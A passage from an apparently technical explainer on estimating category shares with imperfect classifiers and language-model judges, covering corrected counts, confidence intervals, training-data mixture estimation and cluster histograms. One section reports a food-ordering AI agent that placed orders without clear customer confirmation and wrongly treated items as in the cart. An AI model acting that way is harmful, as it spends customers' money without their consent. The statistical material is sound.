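*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested the correction on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. Language models judged the same pairs, and their judgements were used to rank six models by share of wins. The paper then compared this ranking with the one from the users' votes. The labelled data were a random 10% of the pairs, redrawn 100 times. With Gemini-3-Flash as judge, the raw counts never reproduced the users' ranking, while the corrected counts did in 37% of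 the draws. With GPT-4.1, the raw counts reproduced it in 86% of the draws and the corrected counts in only 46%. When 40% of the pairs were labelled, the correction helped GPT-4.1 too, raising the rate from 61% to 75%.

### Labelling the test data by hand instead

If people can read the test data, they can label 475 messages drawn at random and get the same standard error of 1 point, without a classifier, a reference set or the assumption of label shift. The running detector needs about 1,900 labels for the same precision, even with the best split and unlimited unlabelled data. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of an expert label at about 16 times the cost of a judge's score. At that ratio, the cheapest combination for the running detector is roughly 10,900 classified messages and 2,430 labels, which costs as much as 3,100 hand labels.

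*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives when using a classifier gives a more precise estimate of the share than the labelled items alone. It assumes that the labelled items are a random sample with the same mix as the test data, and that unlabelled data are unlimited. A classifier that is equally accurate on both kinds of item must have a J above 0.71, which means being right more than 85% of the time on each. Just above that threshold, it improves the estimate only for shares near one half. If it is right 90% of the time, it does so for shares between 17% and 83%. For a share of 5%, it must be right about 96% of the time. The detector in the running example never improves on the labelled items alone, though it matches their precision at a share of 43%.

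The paper tested seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena. None was accurate enough, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another collection of answers with human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

When the labelled items are a random part of the test data, the team can use them more efficiently than the adjusted count does. The estimate starts from the share among the labelled items and then adds a correction:

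π̂ = (share among labelled items) + λ · (c in the unlabelled data − c among the labelled items)

If the detector happens to flag fewer labelled items than unlabelled ones, the labelled sample probably contains too little code, and the correction raises the estimate. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The weight λ depends on how good the detector is. The formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* give the number of hand labels needed for a standard error of 1 point at a share of 5%, with unlimited unlabelled data:

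| Detector | Hand labels needed |
|---|---|
| None | 475 |
| 60% and 40% | 471 |
| 80% and 10% | 380 |
| 95% and 5% | 262 |

With the best λ, a poor detector does not increase the number of labels needed. For the detector in the running example, the best λ is about 0.28, which reduces that number by a fifth. The original version of the method always uses λ = 1, which would require about 980 labels here, twice as many as without a detector.

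These savings disappear if the labelled items have a different mix from the test data. *Causal Judge Evaluation* tests a related method, which learns from labelled items how to convert a judge's numerical score into an expert's label. When the mix was the same, this method's confidence intervals were about nine times narrower than those of the adjusted count, whose J was around 0.44. But its estimates were 14 points too low when 30% of the labelled items were positive, and 14 points too high when 70% were. The average bias of the adjusted count stayed below 0.7 points at every mix. The adjusted count is therefore the better choice when the labels come from somewhere other than the test data, though it makes poor use of labels from the test data itself.

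### When a crude classifier is still worthwhile

Some labels come free with their source. For example, articles in the German edition of Wikipedia are in German, so a team can collect a million labelled items for a language detector without paying anyone. With a million labelled items of each kind and a million unlabelled ones, even the detector with a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40% estimates a 5% share with a standard error of 0.34 points. However, small differences between the labelled data and the test data can cause large errors with such a weak detector. If its false-positive rate on the test data is 41% instead of 40%, the estimate becomes 9.8%, nearly twice the true share.

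A classifier also pays off when the team has many test sets to measure. Hand-labelling 475 messages every week for a year takes 24,700 labels, while the running detector's 1,900 serve for all 52 weeks if its error rates stay the same. The errors from the reference set repeat every week, so averaging the weekly estimates doesn't reduce them. They do largely cancel when the team compares two weeks, because the false-positive rate drops out:

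π̂₂ − π̂₁ = (c₂ − c₁) / J

Suppose code grows from 5% to 7% of messages, and the team has a million messages a week and 1,000 labelled items of each kind. The standard error of each week's estimate is more than one percentage point, but the standard error of the estimated 2-point rise is less than 0.1 points. A detector too crude to measure a component's share accurately can therefore still measure its growth.

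Finally, a classifier may be the only option when nobody is allowed to read the data, as with the ChatGPT messages that Chatterji and colleagues studied.

### Confidence intervals for a corrected count

The simplest 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance above. It fails when the classifier makes no errors on a small reference set, because a measured rate of exactly 0% or 100% has an estimated variance of zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* avoids this by adding one correct and one incorrect judgement to the counts for each kind of labelled item, and about two positive and two negative judgements to the unlabelled counts, before computing the rates.

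In simulations with 1,000 unlabelled and 200 labelled items, the judge accepted 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. Intervals corrected for these errors contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy was. Intervals around the raw count almost never contained it, except at a few accuracies where the errors cancelled. On Chatbot Arena, the corrected intervals contained the true share of wins in 95% to 99% of draws, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

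The paper also states that about 200 labelled items are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points, but this seems optimistic. In that example, the judge accepts 30% of the answers, which is also its false-positive rate, so the estimated accuracy is zero and the lower half of the interval, which would be negative, is cut off. Even with that half removed, the paper's formula gives a width of about 13 points with 100 labels of each kind. If the judge accepted half of the answers, the width would be about 21 points.

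The resampling method from the last section, called the bootstrap, also gives an interval, which is the middle 95% of the redrawn estimates. The redraws must include the labelled data, or the interval will ignore the largest source of error. They should also keep related items together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* estimated the share of similar pairs among 65,704 pairs of reviewer comments on 82 scientific papers. Pairs from the same paper resemble each other, so each of the 10,000 redraws picked whole papers and then drew new error rates for the judge.

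Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, show how wide such intervals can be. They asked 17 language models to respond in their own words to statements from questionnaires on authoritarian attitudes. Three other models judged each response, and it counted as authoritarian only if all three agreed. On 200 responses that the researchers had labelled, this rule caught 38% of the authoritarian responses and wrongly flagged 3% of the others, so J = 0.35. Their bootstrap resampled both the responses and the labels. The estimated share of authoritarian responses was 52.1% for EuroLLM 9B, with an interval from 33% to 100%, and 21.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, with an interval from 11% to 42%.

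The estimate of 52.1% corresponds to a counted share of about 21%. If the judges caught only 21% of authoritarian responses instead of 38%, the same count would mean that every response was authoritarian, which is why the interval reaches 100%. For a component this common, most of the uncertainty comes from the true-positive rate. The strict rule that suits rare components is a poor choice here because it leaves that rate low and hard to measure. Flagging a response when two of the three judges agreed might have been better.

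*Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* measured how the width of the intervals depends on the classifier and the data. Its simulations used normally distributed scores for each class and varied the distance between the two distributions, so that the best possible J ranged from about 0.20 to 0.79. Intervals from all the methods narrowed as the classes moved apart and as either the labelled or the unlabelled set grew. The paper's own Bayesian histogram method gave the narrowest intervals when the classifier was good (a best J of 0.55 or more) and there was more than one labelled item for every two unlabelled ones. With 250 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled film or book reviews, EM with a bootstrap was at least as precise. Eight histogram bins were enough, and with 16 or 32 the intervals in some cases contained the true share too rarely. These results support improving the classifier,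 although Schumacher and colleagues found that tuning one for accuracy often helped little.

### A judge that flagged nothing

No amount of data could have produced an estimate for one batch in *Catching One in Five*, where the automated check passed all 100 conversations even though human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The check monitored an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, and the defects included orders that the agent placed without a clear confirmation and items that it wrongly treated as being in the cart.

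A count of zero can be informative if the error rates are known. Suppose a check catches 20% of defective conversations and never raises a false alarm. If it flags none of 100 conversations, it would probably flag fewer than 3% in the long run, so the defect rate is probably below 15%. But the check in this study failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, and could not catch other defects. Its true-positive and false-positive rates for those defects were both zero, so their difference, J, was also zero and the adjusted count became 0/0.

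The language model behind the check had detected many of the problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of these notes described a faulty confirmation or a wrong cart. Its scoring sheet had categories only for understanding the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The software that passed or failed conversations did not use these scores or notes. The company could instead have counted the notes and corrected the count for how often the model writes a note for defective and for sound conversations. The paper suggests measuring these rates on about 200 human-labelled turns.

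Those labels would also contain errors. When two people independently read 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and most of the differences were real defects that one of them had missed. The variance formula treats the reference labels as correct, so it leaves out this error.

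## Components that cannot be told apart or are missing from the list

The food-ordering check in the last section had a J of zero for most defects, so no amount of data could have shown how common they were. Shares are identifiable if unlimited unlabelled data would determine them uniquely. For an estimate based on a classifier, this means different mixes always produce different distributions of classifier outputs.

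A component's output pattern is the fraction of its items that get each output (its row in a confusion matrix). The shares of two components are identifiable if their patterns differ. With three components, the shares may not be identifiable even if all the patterns differ, because one pattern can be a mixture of the other two. For example, suppose a classifier is always right about web pages and code, but labels half of all academic papers "web" and the other half "code". A test set of only academic papers then gives the same counts as one that is half web pages and half code.

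With four or more components, the shares can be ambiguous even if no pattern is a mixture of the others. Suppose component A gives outputs 1 and 2 equally often, B gives 2 and 3, C gives 3 and 4, and D gives 4 and 1. An equal mix of A and C gives each output a quarter of the time, and so does an equal mix of B and D. The general condition for unique shares is linear independence, which means that no pattern equals a weighted sum of the others, even with negative weights. Here D equals A − B + C, so the condition fails. The invertible matrix that Lipton and colleagues require guarantees linear independence.

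### Patterns that are nearly alike

Identifiable shares can still be out of reach in practice. Suppose a classifier tries to tell files in the programming language C from files in C++, and does little better than chance:

| True component | Labelled "C" | Labelled "C++" |
|---|---|---|
| C | 52% | 48% |
| C++ | 48% | 52% |

J is 0.04, so the shares are identifiable. If half the test files are C, the classifier labels 50% of them "C", and the adjusted count is (50 − 48) / 4 = 50%. Small errors move this estimate a long way:

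| Error | Estimated share of C |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| The count is 50.5% instead of 50% | 62.5% |
| The count is 49.5% instead of 50% | 37.5% |
| The team measured the false-positive rate as 49% instead of 48% | 33% |
| The team measured the false-positive rate as 47% instead of 48% | 60% |

With 10,000 test files, the count has a standard error of 0.5 points, so errors like the first two are common. To estimate the share with a standard error of 1 point, the team would need about 1.6 million files and would have to know the error rates exactly.

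Now suppose that 40% of the 10,000 files are Python. The classifier labels 95% of the Python files "Python", along with 5% of the others, and it still confuses C with C++ almost half the time. Even if the error rates are known exactly, the standard error is about 10 points for the C estimate and about 10 points for the C++ estimate. For their combined share it is about 0.5 points, because estimating that share only requires separating Python from the other two.

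The team can therefore merge the two languages and report one share for "C or C++". This is safe because the two patterns are so similar that the merged group has almost the same pattern whatever the proportions of C and C++. Merging components with different patterns, such as web pages and academic papers, would require a reference set that mixes them in the same proportions as the test data, so it is better to estimate their shares separately and add them up.

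### Estimating what a language model was trained on

Developers of language models rarely publish the make-up of their training data. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, try to recover it from text that the model writes. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on reference documents from each source, such as Wikipedia or GitHub.
2. Run it on other reference documents and average its probabilities to get a soft confusion matrix.
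3. Have the language model write text in response to neutral prompts, which are meant not to push it towards any subject, and average the classifier's probabilities over this text.
4. Use constrained least squares to find the shares that best reproduce those averages.

Label shift here means that the code a model writes looks like the code it was trained on, although it may write code more or less often than its training mix would suggest. Luo and colleagues tested the method on eight models whose developers have published their training mix. They used three lists of components and took the reference data from public training collections:

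| Components | Reference data | Models | Overlap accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 broad sources | SlimPajama | LLaMA-1 7B, LLaMA-1 65B, OLMo 1B, Amber | 95.1%, 94.3%, 94.5%, 78.9% |
| 17 narrower sources | The Pile | Pythia 2.8B, Pythia 12B, GPT-Neo 2.7B | 63.2%, 66.0%, 61.9% |
| 87 programming languages | The Stack | StarCoder | 30.4% |

The method's overlap accuracy of 95.1% for LLaMA-1 7B is only 13.5 points higher than answering "100% web" would score, since web pages make up 81.6% of the model's training data. The method estimates the shares of web pages and books to within 0.01 points, but it puts GitHub at 8.3% instead of 4.5%, and ArXiv and StackExchange at less than 0.1% each instead of 2.5%. For a later model, OLMo-2, web pages make up 95.5% of the data, so the method's score of 89.2% is worse than answering "100% web".

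### How much the classifier and the correction matter

Luo and colleagues compared several classifiers. The crudest kind used only word frequencies, giving more weight to words that occur in few documents. The best was DistilBERT, a small pretrained language network that they fine-tuned for the task. The table gives overlap accuracies in per cent, and its second column shows the score for assigning the whole mix to the largest component:

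| Model | Largest component only | Word frequencies, corrected | Fine-tuned network, uncorrected | Fine-tuned network, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 65B | 81.6 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 94.3 |
| LLaMA-1 7B | 81.6 | 86.8 | 93.4 | 95.1 |
| OLMo 1B | 81.1 | 85.1 | 92.8 | 94.5 |
| Amber | 68.5 | 59.6 | 77.4 | 78.9 |
| StarCoder | 13.0 | 28.6 | 26.5 | 30.4 |

For LLaMA-1 65B, a classifier based on word frequencies does almost as well as the fine-tuned network. For Amber it scores 19 points lower than the network, and lower than a guess of "100% web". With 87 programming languages, the better classifier improves the score by less than 2 points. A crude classifier can therefore be good enough when components differ in vocabulary, as code and encyclopaedia articles do, but a better one helps little when many components look alike. Part of the variation comes from the language models themselves.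 The two LLaMA models have the same published training mix, but the word-frequency classifier scores 6 points higher on the larger one.

A small reference set also works well with six sources. The fine-tuned network reached 85.8% on LLaMA-1 7B with 100 documents per source and 93.7% with 1,000. Going from 5,000 to 10,000 lowered the score from 95.1% to 92.4%.

Correcting with the confusion matrix improves the result on LLaMA-1 7B only slightly, from 93.4% to 95.1%, probably because the fine-tuned network seldom confuses such broad sources. This removes about a quarter of the error. Some of the remaining error may arise because the method estimates the mix of sources in the text the model writes, while Luo and colleagues compare that estimate with the mix in its training data.

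The prompts affect the mix that the model writes. These are the overlap accuracies for four of the six prompt styles that Luo and colleagues tried:

| Prompt style | OLMo 1B | LLaMA-1 7B | Amber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 94.5% | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| Conversational | 85.2% | 85.7% | 92.4% |
| Expository | 22.7% | 90.6% | 91.5% |
| Coding | 22.7% | 66.7% | 36.8% |

A model that gets coding prompts writes more code, and a confusion matrix cannot correct for this because the classifier has labelled the text correctly. Luo and colleagues chose neutral prompts, which were the most reliable overall, but they could tell this only because they knew the true mixes. For a fairer test, they made all their choices using earlier OLMo models and then applied the method unchanged to OLMo-3. It scored 86.4%, against 76.9% for an estimate of "100% web". The estimated web share was nearly right, but the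 method put Wikipedia at 8.3% instead of 0.04% and books at 3.4% instead of 12.6%.

### Which components to merge

Two of the original sources for LLaMA-1 are Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and C4, a filtered subset of it. When Luo and colleagues treated them as separate sources, the overlap accuracy fell from 95.1% to 42.4% for LLaMA-1 7B and from 94.5% to 19.5% for OLMo 1B. If the other estimates for LLaMA-1 7B stayed the same, about 53% of the whole mix was assigned to the wrong one of these two sources. Their patterns are so similar that moving most of the web share from one to the other barely changes the predicted outputs.

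The score could have risen after merging even if the fit did not improve. Adding two estimated shares together never lowers the overlap accuracy, and it raises the accuracy when an excess in one share cancels a shortfall in the other. The separate fit may already have had the web total right, in which case merging only removed a distinction that the data could not support.

The 17-source results suggest other merges. Pythia 12B was trained on The Pile, which includes full biomedical papers (PubMed Central), biomedical abstracts (PubMed Abstracts) and descriptions of research grants (NIH ExPorter):

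| Source | True share | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central | 16.7% | 4.7% |
| PubMed Abstracts | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| NIH ExPorter | 0.4% | 7.5% |
| All three | 20.6% | 13.2% |

The method overestimates the share of grant descriptions by a factor of more than 20, probably because they read like the abstracts of papers. Adding up the three estimates raises the model's overlap accuracy from 66% to 73%, but the biomedical total is still 7 points too low.

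For StarCoder, the estimated shares of Java and JavaScript are zero, although they make up 13.0% and 9.7% of the training data, and the estimated share of Python is 27.0% instead of 9.1%. Luo and colleagues point to the mean absolute error of 0.018 as a sign that the method still filters out irrelevant languages, but with 87 components this error cannot exceed about 0.023, so 0.018 is large. They suggest estimating the shares in stages, from broad groups to narrower ones. That would at least show at which level the estimates stop being reliable.

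Before it sees any test data, a team can look for components to merge by making artificial test sets with known mixes from its reference set and estimating the shares in each. It can then merge any components whose estimates vary widely while their sum stays stable.

### When only one component has reference examples

All these methods assume that the list of components is complete. Luo and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on mixes in which toxic text made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the tokens. With "toxic" as an eighth component, the method estimated its share at 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. Without that component, the method would have divided the toxic text among the other seven, since the estimated shares must add up to 1.

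A complete list is often impossible to draw up. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) gives the example of a sensor that should count one species of insect but also records other species nearby. Nobody can collect reference examples of everything that might fly past. The team then has a sample of one component, A, and a sample of the mixture, but no examples of the rest:

p_test(x) = π p_A(x) + (1 − π) p_rest(x)

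Estimating π from these two samples is called mixture proportion estimation. Jain, White and colleagues (2016) prove in *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* that every positive share π of component A, up to a maximum, fits the data equally well. The maximum is the smallest value of p_test(x) / p_A(x) over all x that A can produce. With a larger π, component A would account for more of some item than the test data contain, so the rest of the mixture would need a negative probability for that item.

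The detector with four outputs from the section on probabilities shows how this works. The true share of A was 25%, but suppose the team has no reference examples of B:

| Output | Share of A's messages | Share of test messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 50% | 16.25% | 0.325 |
| High | 30% | 18.75% | 0.625 |
| Low | 15% | 26.25% | 1.75 |
| Very low | 5% | 38.75% | 7.75 |

The smallest ratio is 0.325, so A's share is at most 32.5%. This is 7.5 points too high because 5% of B's messages also get a very high output. B's pattern equals 10% of A's pattern plus 90% of something else, and the bound counts that tenth of B as A: 25% + 0.1 × 75% = 32.5%. In general, if a fraction ρ of the remainder looks exactly like A,

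π_max = π + (1 − π) · ρ

The bound equals the true share only if ρ = 0, meaning that no part of the remainder looks like a sample of A. This condition, called irreducibility, holds if some of A's items are unmistakable, even if the classifier cannot separate all of A from everything else. If 30% of code messages contain an error log and no other messages do, the share of code is the share of messages with error logs divided by 0.3.

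Small violations of irreducibility matter a great deal for rare components. If A makes up 1% of the data and 5% of the remainder looks like A, the bound is almost 6%. The team cannot easily check for this. Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026) point out in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* that irreducibility is a property of the remainder, which nobody observes on its own, so unlabelled mixtures alone cannot in general confirm it.

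### Reducing the problem to a single score

Finding the smallest ratio directly would mean estimating probabilities for whole texts or images, which is very hard. Lin and Long (2018), in *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, use a classifier to avoid this. They label every reference item of A as 1 and every unlabelled item as 0, train a classifier to predict this label, and keep only its score for each item. The ideal score rises as the ratio p_test(x) / p_A(x) falls, so the highest-scoring items have the smallest ratio. They prove that the ideal scores give the same bound as the original data.

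*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) describes Best Bin Estimation, a simple way to get the bound from the scores. For each threshold, the method divides the fraction of unlabelled items above it by the fraction of reference items above it, and keeps the smallest result. If 10% of the unlabelled messages and 40% of the reference code messages score above some threshold, code makes up at most 25% of the data.

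A very high threshold leaves few items in the numerator and denominator of each ratio, and the smallest of many noisy ratios may be too small by chance. The estimate can then fall below the true share, even though the exact bound cannot. Lin and Long raise the threshold as the amount of data grows, but slowly, so that enough items remain above it. As with the confusion matrix, the team should calculate the ratios on data it did not use to train the classifier.

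### Replacing irreducibility with independence

In *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026) estimate the share by assuming that two features are independent within one component, such as the remainder, rather than assuming irreducibility.

Suppose each of two features appears in 80% of A's items, and both appear in 70%. In the remainder, each appears in 20% of items, and because they are independent, both appear in 4%. If A makes up half the test data, each feature appears in 50% of the test items and both appear in 37%. The team knows the figures for A and for the test data. It tries out possible shares of A, subtracts A's contribution each time, and checks whether the features are independent in what is left:

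| Share of A tried | Remaining items with both features | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22.9% | 13.8% |
| 40% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| 50% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 52% | 1.3% | 3.1% |

The two columns match at 50%, the true share. The smallest ratio would give an upper bound of 0.37 / 0.7 = 53%.

Hirose and colleagues compared their method with three older ones on simulated data and three public datasets, with 2,000 items in each sample and true shares of 20%, 50% and 70%. They broke irreducibility on purpose by moving 20% of A's items into the remainder. These are the average errors in percentage points:

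| Method | Simulated | Shuttle | Wine | Dry Bean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEDPUL | 4.3 | 11.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| KM2 | 2.7 | 15.2 | 12.9 | 2.9 |
| EN | 6.3 | 7.5 | 11.0 | 10.7 |
| Hirose and colleagues | 1.3 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

The comparison favours the new method because they also resampled the features of the public datasets to make them independent. In another experiment they left the features unchanged and looked for pairs that were already independent. With a true share of 50%, the average errors ranged from 1.8 to 5.0 points. But they found those pairs using labelled examples of the remainder, which a team in this situation does not have.

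The team can at least test the independence assumption without labels. In simulations with two mixtures of 2,000 items each and unknown shares, Hirose and colleagues' test rejected independence in 99.4% of runs when the features had a correlation of 0.2, and in 4.2% when they were independent. Suitable features may be hard to find in text, because words about the same subject tend to occur together. Kanamori and colleagues extend the idea to cases where there are several unlabelled mixtures with different shares, such as messages from different months, but no pure sample of any component.

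### A new topic after launch

Suppose a company classifies uploaded documents as web pages, code or academic papers, using the classifier from the section on corrected counts. After launch, users start uploading a fourth kind of document, long reports written by AI research tools. The classifier labels 55% of these reports "web", 7.5% "code" and 37.5% "academic".

| | Web | Code | Academic | AI reports |
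|---|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Counted share | 60% | 21% | 19% | not on the list |
| Corrected share | 60% | 20% | 20% | not on the list |

The reports' pattern is halfway between those of web pages and academic papers, so the correction assigns half of the reports to each. The team would conclude that academic papers are twice as common as they are. The corrected shares are valid and reproduce the counts exactly, so the team has no reason to suspect a problem.

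More detailed outputs might reveal that a component is missing. If the classifier is usually confident about the three listed components but unsure about the reports, no mix of the three reference histograms will reproduce the histogram of the test data. But the classifier has learned only what separates web pages, code and academic papers, so its outputs may not reflect what is distinctive about the reports. A new classifier trained to tell reference documents from unlabelled ones is more likely to detect it.

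Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, train one such classifier for each listed component. They use its scores to find a region where that component is common and the new one never appears. Suppose 30% of academic papers fall into such a region and no other documents do. If 3% of the test documents are in it, 10% of the test data are academic papers. Similar regions give 50% for web pages and 20% for code, which leaves 20% for the new component. When the listed components overlap in these regions, Guan and Tibshirani solve a linear system, as in the ordinary correction, but without requiring the listed shares to add up to 1.

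If some AI reports fall into the academic region, the estimate for academic papers is too high. If 3% of them do, the estimate rises from 10% to 12%, and the share left for the reports falls to 18%. Such errors always raise the estimates for the listed components, so the remaining share is best read as a minimum. Guan and Tibshirani's default regions contain 80% of each listed component, so avoiding this error would require the new component to lie outside most of the space that the listed ones occupy. Smaller regions reduce the risk but contain fewer documents, which makes the estimate noisier.

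Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, briefly prove that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If half of each listed component moves into the new one, the test data look exactly the same. In the example, 25% web pages, 10% code, 5% academic papers and 60% "new" documents would fit as well as the true mix. They assume that the logarithm of the ratio between any two components' probabilities is a simple function, typically linear, of features the team has chosen. Under this assumption, the components may overlap everywhere.

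They tested this on 2,000 mobile phones in four price classes, with the most expensive class missing from the reference set:

| Price class | True share | Liu and colleagues | PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 20.7% | 11.2% |
| Second | 20% | 18.8% | 13.3% |
| Third | 20% | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Highest (new) | 40% | 41.4% | 38.8% |

PULSE, an earlier method that relies on regions without overlap, estimates the new class's share almost correctly but gets the listed classes' shares badly wrong. The other method's 95% intervals contain all four true shares. Its assumption probably suits these data well, since price classes have a natural order. The team could not confirm that AI reports fit the same formula without examples of them.

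New components also appear in real use. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, tested Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, after the release of GPT-5.4. It flagged only 34% of the new model's texts as wholly or partly AI-written, although it was nearly perfect on older models. If GPT-5.4 wrote 30% of a set of essays, humans wrote the rest, and the detector raised no false alarms, it would flag about 10% of the essays. Correcting that figure with a true-positive rate of 96%, measured on older models, would give an estimate of only 11%.

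Ren and colleagues instead treat human writing as the component with reference examples. In the simplest version of their idea, they look for a classifier that accepts all the reference human texts and as few unlabelled texts as possible. The fraction of unlabelled texts it accepts is the human share, and the rest is AI-written, whichever model wrote it. This works if some classifier can separate human from AI text almost perfectly, which they found was true in their experiments.

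It also requires the human texts to look the same as before. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) shows that the conditions that identify the shares under label shift are no longer enough when the listed components change as a new one appears. Human writing does change, and Ren and colleagues tested an existing estimator by training it on scientific abstracts from 2010 and applying it to abstracts from 2020, when almost none could have been AI-written. It estimated that 15.1% of sentences were AI-written.

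## Using clusters instead of labelled categories

Every method so far needs a list of components and reference examples of at least one of them. Clustering needs neither. An algorithm sorts a large collection of text into groups of similar documents, and the team treats those groups as the components:

1. Embed a large corpus. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, and documents with similar content get similar lists.
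2. Cluster the lists with k-means. This algorithm starts with K centres, assigns each document to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its documents, and repeats the last two steps until little changes.
3. Embed the test items with the same model and assign each to its nearest centre.
4. Divide the number of test items in each cluster by n. These fractions form the cluster histogram.

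If 200 test messages fall into four clusters of 90, 60, 40 and 10, the histogram is 45%, 30%, 20% and 5%. These shares need no correction. A cluster is by definition the set of items nearest to its centre, so assigning items to clusters produces no errors and the confusion matrix has ones on its diagonal.

Embedding the corpus takes the most computing time, but the team does it only once. *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered Importance Sampling* (Grangier, Fan and colleagues, 2024) puts the time at 5,400 hours on one graphics processor for 34.6 trillion tokens. At that rate, embedding a million messages of 200 tokens each would take about two minutes.

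New components are still a problem when the team uses clusters instead of a list of components. If the corpus contains no AI-written reports like those in the last section, no cluster represents them. When such reports appear later, each joins the cluster with the nearest centre and adds to that cluster's share.

### A cluster that mixes two kinds of document

Cluster shares are seldom what the team wants to know. It may want to build a test set with the same mix by drawing documents from the corpus, or to report what the messages are about. Both uses assume that the test items in a cluster look like the corpus documents in it:

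p_test(x) = Σ_c h_c p_corpus(x | c)

Here h_c is the share of test items in cluster c. This is the label-shift assumption with clusters as the components.

Suppose one cluster holds all the documents about diabetes. In the corpus, 80% of the cluster's documents are product pages and 20% are research articles. The test data come from a medical library, and 30% of its documents fall into this cluster, all of them research articles.

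| | Product pages | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus documents in the cluster | 80% | 20% |
| Test documents in the cluster | 0% | 100% |
| Share of all test data, according to the formula | 24% | 6% |
| True share of all test data | 0% | 30% |

The histogram correctly gives the cluster's share as 30%, but a test set drawn from the corpus to match the histogram would contain 24% product pages and only a fifth as many articles as it should. A company that sells glucose meters could have the same histogram and no articles.

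The team can test the assumption by training a classifier to tell test documents from corpus documents within one cluster. If the two kinds of document are alike, the classifier will do no better than chance. In the diabetes cluster, a classifier that recognises research articles would be right 90% of the time on equal numbers of test and corpus documents. Smaller clusters may fix the problem, because product pages and research articles could then fall into separate clusters.

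When each item is a pair, such as a source text and a target text, the team can also choose more carefully within each cluster. *CRAFT* (2026) first matches the distribution of source texts in a validation set, then picks the pairs in each cluster whose target texts are closest to the validation targets. It therefore relies less on randomly chosen documents from a cluster being typical of the test data.

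### How many clusters to use

With few clusters, each one is large and probably mixes several kinds of document. Grangier, Katharopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Need a Small Specialized Language Model?*, clustered the C4 web corpus and then assigned nine other kinds of text to the clusters, including scientific papers, court opinions and film subtitles. With four clusters, at least three of the nine kinds must have their largest share in the same cluster. The cluster with the most arXiv papers held 95% of them when there were four clusters, 55% with 64 and 29% with 1,024.

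With many clusters, each one receives few test items and the histogram becomes noisy. The estimated share of a cluster has a standard error of √(h_c(1 − h_c)/n), and the average absolute error is about 0.8 times that. For K clusters of equal size, the shortfall in overlap accuracy is therefore

1 − overlap accuracy ≈ 0.4 · √(K/n)

The table shows this shortfall for different numbers of clusters and test items. When there are fewer items than clusters, the formula overstates the shortfall, and e^(−n/K) is more accurate.

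| Clusters | 1,000 items | 100,000 items | 1,000,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 4,096 | 78% | 8% | 2.6% |
| 262,144 | more than 99% | 68% | 20% |

Real test data do better than this if they concentrate in a few clusters. A rough way to allow for this is to replace K with an effective number of clusters, e^H, where H = −Σ h_c log h_c is the entropy of the histogram. If all clusters are equally full, e^H equals K. Grangier and colleagues report the entropies for 1,024 clusters, which give these values:

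| Text | Share in the largest cluster | Effective number of clusters | Shortfall with 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 29% | 13 | 5% |
| Stack Exchange posts | 31% | 26 | 6% |
| PubMed abstracts | 6% | 84 | 12% |
| Wikipedia articles | 3% | 281 | 21% |
| C4 itself | less than 1% | 944 | 39% |

These shortfalls are probably slightly too low, because a long tail of rare clusters adds more noise than the entropy reflects. Even so, a thousand arXiv papers are enough for a usable histogram over 1,024 clusters, while a thousand random web pages are not. Messages to a chat assistant are probably closer to the web pages.

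The team can estimate the noise without knowing the true shares. It splits the test sample at random into two halves, computes a histogram for each, and takes half the sum of the absolute differences between them. The result is about twice the error in the full sample's histogram. If the halves differ by 30%, for example, the full histogram is off by about 15%, and the team should use fewer clusters or more items.

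### CRISP and 16.7 million clusters

The first of the two papers by Grangier and colleagues introduced the cluster histogram as a way to train a small language model on a subject for which little text exists. The second scaled it up and named it CRISP, short for clustered importance sampling. The training program repeatedly draws a cluster at random according to the histogram of the small sample, then draws a random corpus document from that cluster. This weights each corpus document by h_c / r_c, where h_c is its cluster's share of the small sample and r_c is the cluster's share of the corpus. Lipton and colleagues estimate the same kind of ratio from a confusion matrix. The section on the cost of wrong estimates covers whether a model should train on exactly the test mix.

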